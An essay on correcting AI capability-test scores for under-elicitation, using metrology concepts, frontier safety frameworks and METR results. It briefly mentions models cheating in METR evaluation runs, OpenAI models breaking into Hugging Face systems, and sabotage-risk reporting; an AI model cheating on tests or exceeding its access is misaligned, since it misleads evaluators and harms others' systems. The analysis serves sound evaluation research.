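The October 2024 policy replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of future improvement. Version 2.2 kept this approach, and Anthropic had to forecast how likely further training and elicitation were to raise the test results before the next full round of testing. Anthropic also left some margin in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the meantime, though it described these effects as very difficult to estimate. Such a forecast provides much of the information needed for a correction, but Anthropic used it to judge whether the model was far enough from the threshold and did not add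 it to the score.

Google DeepMind (2025) continues to apply some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The current version of its policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), adds "tracked capability levels" in some domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes these levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

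### When a developer can't rule out a threshold

If a developer can't show that a model is below a threshold, even with a margin, it can apply the safeguards as if the model had reached it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to do this whenever it couldn't make the case that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold. Anthropic expected that it might be in this position for a substantial period, with models that it couldn't clear even though they weren't demonstrably close to the threshold.

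Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows how difficult such a judgment can be. The threshold was the ability to do all the work of a remote entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A model over the threshold would have required a similar analysis, so Anthropic took one of the precautions without declaring that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold.

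Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version has no rule about acting as though a model has passed a threshold. Instead, Anthropic discusses in its Risk Reports whether it believes a model has done so. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and points out that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

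OpenAI's decision on Astra is the clearest recent case of treating a threshold as reached. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI based the decision on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert judgment.

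Before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI tightened security around the model, paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity being monitored. The company had also paused part of its training for two weeks because of Astra and because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

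By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests, and it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later it released Astra with stronger protections, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The August precautions therefore turned out to be justified, though one case can't show how often such a policy would restrict a model that later proves harmless.

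The August statement gives OpenAI's conclusion and what it was doing in response, but no test scores, so readers could not check how close Astra was to the threshold or make their own allowance for a shortfall. The statement also doesn't mention under-elicitation, so the doubt may have come from incomplete testing rather than from a suspicion that the scores were too low.

The Preparedness Framework did not clearly require the decision either. It commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, which is a harder condition to meet than being unable to rule it out. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions treating models that can't be ruled out as having crossed a threshold, but as an example of a safety margin that OpenAI has applied out of caution. In August the company announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to reflect the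 capabilities of future models.

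## Whether the reasons for not correcting hold for AI capability scores

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could adjust a capability score reliably. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), a developer that argues for a model's safety from test results must either elicit performance close to the model's ceiling or know how to extrapolate to that ceiling from the observed score, for example by using past improvements in elicitation. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can't put an upper bound on a model's abilities, because no principled method shows whether elicitation is as good as it could be. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including that elicitation was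 adequate, though they doubt that anyone can yet justify many of these assumptions well.

These positions concern how much testers can know about a shortfall. Laboratories leave known biases uncorrected because correction costs too much, the estimate of the bias is unreliable, the method defines the measurand, or they are following a convention. Each reason has conditions, and it excuses an unadjusted AI score only if the score meets them.

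### A score of 40 and a threshold of 50

Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on a hacking test, with a standard uncertainty of 4 points because the test has a limited number of tasks. The developer requires extra safeguards for any model that could score 50 with thorough elicitation. Taken at face value, the score is 2.5 standard uncertainties below the threshold, and the chance that the model is above it is 0.6%.

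Now suppose the tester suspects that the score is too low by somewhere between 0 and 20 points, with all values equally likely. The GUM's treatment of titration, where the error also runs in one direction, suggests adding the expected shortfall of 10 points and including a standard uncertainty of 20/√12, or 5.8 points:

estimate: 40 + 10 = 50

standard uncertainty: √(4² + 5.8²) = 7.0

The estimate is now exactly at the threshold, and there is a 50% chance that the model is above it. The model gave the same answers in both cases. Leaving the score at 40 means assuming the shortfall is zero, the lowest value the tester considers possible.

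The result depends heavily on the assumed range.

| Suspected shortfall (points) | Adjusted score | Standard uncertainty | Chance that the model is above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4.0 | 0.6% |
| 0 to 5 | 42.5 | 4.3 | 4% |
| 0 to 10 | 45 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 0 to 20 | 50 | 7.0 | 50% |
| 0 to 30 | 55 | 9.5 | 67% |
| 0 to 40 | 60 | 12.2 | 75% |

The result also depends on which values within the range are more likely. If the probability is highest at 0 and falls steadily to zero at 20 points, the adjusted score is 46.7 and the chance of being above the threshold is 29% instead of 50%. Real tests don't narrow the choice much, since the measured gaps run from less than half a point to 80 points. But even a range of 0 to 5 makes the chance about six times the one calculated from the raw score.

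### Cost

Adding 10 points to a score is easy, but finding out whether 10 is the right number can be expensive. The tester has to run the model again with larger budgets, other harnesses and perhaps further training, then repeat the work for the next model because the size of the correction changes. Epoch spent at least six times as much looking for further solutions to its Erdős problems as it did on the benchmark run itself.

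Correcting a capability score can have drawbacks besides the expense. In the forum discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a commenter describes a dilemma for evaluators. If they miss relevant capabilities, they create unwarranted confidence, but if they work hard on elicitation in public, they help make AI systems more capable.

Other kinds of bias take little computing power to correct. Testers often use a second AI model to judge answers, and such judges may favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or answers like their own. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that fitting a statistical model to correct for these biases takes negligible computing power compared with a single round of running the models. But this corrects only the marking, so it can't give a model credit for a solution that it would have found with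 more time.

In factories, cost was a good reason to leave a bias uncorrected if the expense recurred and the interval, once widened for the bias, was still narrow enough for the decision. AI testing meets the first condition, because each new model needs a new estimate. Whether it meets the second depends on the score. If the model had scored 10 instead of 40, correcting for a shortfall of 20 points would raise the score only to 30, still five standard uncertainties below the threshold, and the tester could reasonably skip the expensive study. At 40, the suspected range extends to 10 points above the threshold, so the tester must either learn more about the shortfall or allow for the whole range.

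The tester can learn about some biases from runs it has already paid for. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and calculated how the model would have done with smaller budgets. The gain beyond 5 million tokens was modest, which suggests that a larger budget would have added little. METR also read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model didn't have. Without those tasks, the 50% time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

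Existing runs can't show what a different harness would add, so METR tried two others, including OpenAI's own. Both seemed to do worse than METR's standard harness, though METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks. Trying two alternatives doesn't rule out a better one, but it takes much less work than searching for the best. The work involved can justify estimating the shortfall roughly rather than precisely, but it rarely justifies making no estimate when the score is close to the threshold.

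### Unreliable estimates

Testers have a better reason for not correcting scores, which is that any estimate of the bias is unreliable. The gap between a model's score and what it can do varies by model, task and date, and the closest equivalent to a reference material is a model that researchers have deliberately locked. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation part science and part craft, and describes current methods as "poorly transferable across models and tasks". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, so it isn't clear how much elicitation is enough. Eurachem advises laboratories not to correct with a bias estimate they can't trust, and on this evidence few estimates of under-elicitation are very reliable.

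The excuse doesn't cover errors for which testers have reference values. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for the mistakes of AI judges by having people label a sample of answers. The sample shows how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose that it accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones and 55% of all the answers in a test. If p is the share that is really right, then

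0.90p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.55

and p is 50%. Lee and colleagues also include the uncertainty from the labelled sample in the interval around the score, much as the GUM includes the uncertainty of a correction.

Even with human labels, a correction can be unreliable. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compares human and AI ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Calibration looked promising where the AI judges differed consistently from people. For safety and relevance, the average difference was only about 0.2 to 0.4 points, but the judges were so inconsistent that correcting the average would not have been enough.

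Nobody can label the tasks that a model would have solved under better elicitation, so an estimate of the shortfall will usually be worse than an estimate of a judge's bias. But even a poor estimate can be more accurate than assuming the shortfall is zero. If the score has 4 points of noise and the shortfall is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20 points, the typical error is √(4² + 20²/3), or 12.2 points, without an adjustment and 7.0 points after adding 10 points to the score. Ignoring the noise, adding 10 points makes the result worse only if the true shortfall is below 5 points, which has a one in four chance. A cautious tester could add less, since any addition between 0 and 20 points is better on average than none.

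That calculation works because the errors run mainly in one direction. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, write a score as

score = capability + shifts from wording, settings and context + random error

They recover capability from a score that varies with the wording of questions by assuming that the shifts in score average zero over all the natural ways of asking the same question. This is plausible for wording, because rephrasing a question may raise or lower a model's score, but not for a budget that runs out or a harness that deletes the model's notes, since these mostly lower it.

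If the tester has no evidence about the size of the shortfall, any range would be arbitrary. The GUM lets a laboratory assign a distribution to a suspected offset, based on whatever knowledge led to the suspicion. A tester who has nothing more than a suspicion can only report that the score may be too low by an unknown amount. Unreliability is therefore a reason to state a wide range, or to state that the range is unknown. A report of 40 ± 8 that doesn't mention the suspicion would mislead its readers. NIST still lists as an open question how evaluators should identify, quantify and communicate uncertainty, and observes that some benchmark results lack even error bars.

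### Correcting one failure at a time

In its 2024 guidelines, METR proposes a way to adjust scores without estimating the whole shortfall. Testers read the failed runs and sort them by cause. A refusal, a crash or a truncated instruction is a "spurious" failure, because a little training or a software repair would remove it. For these failures, METR recommends that testers fix the fault and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. A mistake in reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a "real" failure, and it still counts as a failure unless the testers had already removed its cause using a separate set of practice tasks.

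METR treats some failures as trade-offs. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere. Testers can repair such failures during the test, or try to remove the most important kinds on the practice tasks and accept the rest.

Suppose the model with a score of 40 was given 100 tasks, and five of its 60 failures were refusals and three were crashes. Counting all eight as successes would raise the score to 48. This is the most generous treatment, because the model might have failed some of the refused tasks anyway. Rerunning the eight tasks would show how many it can solve, and might give a score of 44.

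The adjustment is based on failures that someone has examined, so others can check it against the transcripts. It is incomplete because a transcript doesn't show whether a model that genuinely failed would have succeeded with ten times the budget or with further training. Examining only failures also biases the score upwards, which is why METR called the removal of the seven tasks from the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test a "highly biased procedure". When METR published the 2024 guidelines, it had not tested them in a full evaluation, and it described them as reasoned guesses.

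### When the harness defines the score

A tester could also argue that nothing needs correcting, because a model has no capability apart from the conditions it is tested under. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, writes that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose. Jo and Wilson give an example. In the simplest theory, capability is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Item response theory, which is used in educational testing, also accounts for how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Two models that answer the same share correctly can therefore get different ability estimates. On this view, a score in a named harness with a fixed budget is like a hardness of 64 on the Rockwell C scale, and a different harness measures something else.

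This is a good reason when someone wants to rank models under equal conditions, as ARC Prize does with its Standard harness. But a reader goes beyond the definition by taking the ranking as a statement of what the models can't do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines this problem in academic research and checks whether published studies report enough for readers to tell under what conditions a capability claim holds.

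The reason fails when a threshold concerns what people could do with the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says the goal of elicitation is a score that represents what a motivated bad actor could get out of the model with a comparable amount of prompting, fine-tuning or extra computing power. If two models score 40 but an attacker could easily raise one to 60, a regulator would want to treat them differently, so the decision doesn't concern the score in the tester's harness.

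An attacker's reach has to be defined too. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ widely in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. JCGM warns that an incomplete definition of the measurand can add significant uncertainty. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by specifying, say, a team of three people with $50,000 and six months.

With such a definition, the tester can look for bias before measuring its effect. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), which applies ideas from metrology to machine learning, explains that metrologists assess how far an instrument's actual operating conditions deviate from those in the definition of the measurand. A tester who allowed $300 per attempt can see that a team with $50,000 could spend more, even if nobody knows how many points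 the extra money would add to the score.

Developers don't always make this comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework 50% on this criterion. The framework lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but doesn't show that the developer's effort would match that of likely attackers. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls for a discipline of "model metrology" whose tests would predict how models perform in actual use. If a test predicted how a model would perform when used by the specified attacker, its score would need much less adjustment.

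### Thresholds with the same shortfall

A regulator who compares uncorrected results with a limit based on uncorrected data gets the right answer as long as the two biases match. The same can be true of AI scores. Suppose a developer set its threshold at 50 because an earlier model scored 50 on the hacking test and proved useful to real attackers, and the new model scores 40. If both scores are 10 points too low, the true values are 60 for the threshold and 50 for the new model. Comparing 40 with 50 preserves the true difference, while correcting only the new model's score would wrongly put it at the threshold.

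METR found that removing the seven flawed tasks raised the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28% and that of the earlier GPT-5 by about the same proportion. The flawed tasks had biased both models' scores downward but hardly affected the comparison between them.

Other parts of the shortfall may differ between models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained more from larger budgets in advanced mathematics than the oldest ones did. If an earlier model and a new one both had a capability of 60, but their scores were 10 and 20 points too low respectively, they would be equally dangerous, yet the new one would score 40, which is 10 points below the threshold of 50. Better elicitation can cause the opposite mistake. A new model that scores 50 with no shortfall would trigger the safeguards, although the threshold stands for a capability of 60.

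The convention also becomes weaker over time, because a developer compares a score with a threshold before release, but users keep improving their tools afterwards. Suppose a model scores 45 before release with a shortfall of 10, so its actual capability is 55, below the real threshold of 60. If better tools later add 8 points, users can get 63 from the model, which is above the threshold. The original comparison was correct when it was made, but it no longer describes what users can do with the model.

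The convention doesn't apply to a threshold derived from the harm itself, such as one that marks the ability to break into well-protected systems without human help. A developer may set that threshold at a score of 50 because the tasks seem about as hard as real break-ins. That number wasn't based on an earlier under-elicited score, so it isn't too low in the way the new model's score is, just as a limit based on toxicology isn't lowered by the grain laboratory's losses.

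A fixed convention keeps testers from choosing an adjustment to suit the result, but so does an adjustment method that the regulator sets before the test.

### Objections to an adjustment

One objection is that an adjusted score looks more scientific than it is. In a discussion of *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, a commenter imagines experts using past trends in elicitation to judge whether the risk of a catastrophe is acceptably low. The commenter would welcome this as an improvement, but says the experts would have "vibed out" the resulting probability, and doesn't think the approach would solve the problem of elicitation.

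The 50% in the hacking example deserves the same suspicion because it comes from a range that the tester chose. A range half as wide would have given 16%. But the 0.6% also comes from a choice, which the report of 40 ± 8 doesn't show. The adjusted result of 50 ± 14 has a wider interval, so it implies less precision. The best protection against false precision is to publish the range, the evidence for it and the results for other plausible ranges.

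People might also invent whatever gap suits them. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose 0 to 5 points, while a critic has a reason to choose 0 to 40. METR suggests two checks that would make this harder. Another team could try to improve the model's performance significantly, and people could later compare what systems achieve with what the tester projected.

METR has published a projection of progress that people can check in the second way. It used the results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the growth rate of OpenAI's earlier models to estimate a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. Two months after that date, METR measured 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual rule, just inside the projection. But this retrospective check relies on the later measurement, which depends on how METR counts the runs in which Sol cheated.

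The most serious objection is that scores can also be too high. Contamination, cheating and badly written tests all raise scores, so correcting only for weak elicitation could move a score away from the truth. In METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitoring program flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and people confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. That reduction was slightly larger than the increase from removing the seven flawed tasks.

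METR also finds that AI agents usually do better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings. Some agents could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treated its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on what the agents could do in practice. If a threshold concerns practical harm, this difference calls for a downward adjustment, which may be larger than the upward one.

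These errors are a reason to adjust for everything the tester knows about, as the GUM also asks. The table adds a possible inflation to the hacking example, again treating all values in the range as equally likely.

| Suspected shortfall (points) | Suspected inflation (points) | Adjusted score | Standard uncertainty | Chance that the model is above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | None | 50 | 7.0 | 50% |
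| 0 to 20 | 0 to 10 | 45 | 7.6 | 27% |
| 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 | 40 | 9.1 | 14% |

In the last row, the two expected errors cancel, so the best estimate is the raw score. But the chance that the model is above the threshold is more than 20 times the original 0.6%, because the tester is much less certain of the score. A tester who believes the errors balance still has to widen the interval.

Finally, an adjustment can count the same shortfall twice if the threshold already has a buffer. Phillips and colleagues deal with a similar overlap in one example from factory measurement. An accessory adds a bias of −2.0 µm to a machine, but between 30% and 50% of this is already part of another listed bias. They subtract 40% and count only −1.2 µm, then add a standard uncertainty of 0.12 µm because the overlap isn't known exactly.

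The same method works for a test score. Suppose a model would be dangerous at a score of 60, and the developer set its threshold at 50 to allow 4 points for weak elicitation and 6 for progress before the next test. A tester who knows this split and expects weak elicitation to lower the score by 10 points should add only the 6 that the threshold doesn't cover. A score of 40 then becomes 46, which is below the threshold, whereas adding all 10 points would put it exactly on the threshold.

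### An adjusted score or a separate margin

The tester can either add the expected shortfall to the score and report 50 ± 14, or report 40 ± 8 along with a suspected shortfall of 0 to 20 points and the reasons for that range. A reader who accepts the range can get the same best estimate from either report. The second report is more useful to a reader who doesn't, because they can substitute their own range and recalculate.

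It also helps people compare models. Suppose a second model scores 37 in the same harness, also with a standard uncertainty of 4 points. If the two shortfalls are equal, they cancel, and the difference is 3 points with a standard uncertainty of 5.7. A reader who has only the adjusted scores and assumes their errors are independent would calculate an uncertainty of 9.9.

The weakness of the second report is that people may repeat the 40 and leave out the rest, just as someone can copy a factory reading without its interval. If a committee will compare a single number with the threshold, it should get the adjusted score, with the raw score beside it.

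Neither report settles how much risk is acceptable. Clause 1.4 of the GUM excludes the question of whether "a certain course of action may be safely undertaken", and JCGM leaves such uses of uncertainty to more specific standards. Simply comparing an estimate with a threshold offers little protection when the true value is at the threshold. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows this for manufacturing, where a factory gets approval if an estimated measure of its quality reaches a fixed value. A process whose true quality equals that value passes about half the time, however many parts the factory measures. The remedy is a guard band, a margin that moves the pass mark away from the limit. In the paper's version, the margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of measurements.

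A guard band for AI scores can't shrink in that way, because running more tasks reduces the scatter but not the shortfall. Suppose the developer treats a model as below the threshold only if there is less than a 5% chance that it is above 50. The table shows the highest raw score that passes.

| Suspected shortfall (points) | Highest passing score with a standard uncertainty of 4 points | Highest passing score with four times as many tasks |
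|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 46.7 |
| 0 to 20 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

The model with a score of 40 passes if the tester ignores the shortfall and clearly fails if the tester allows for it. If the tester allows for it, using four times as many tasks would move the pass mark by less than 2 points. Better elicitation, or better evidence that the shortfall is small, would move the pass mark much further.

Guard bands have already been used in AI testing. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) applies JCGM's guidance on conformity to a system that sorts sensor readings into 95 classes. By the time of a later measurement, 53 of those classes were no longer present. Random guessing would pick an absent class 55.8% of the time, and the paper sets the limit for this error at half that rate, 27.9%. The choice of one half is a judgement, but readers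 can see it and argue for a different limit.

For dangerous capabilities, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends sufficiently conservative thresholds as one response to doubts about elicitation. It also recommends that developers document their elicitation and submit the report, with transcripts of individual runs, for independent review. A reviewer who had the raw score, the suspected shortfall and the size of the margin could then tell whether a model passed because of its test results or because the developer had assumed a small shortfall.
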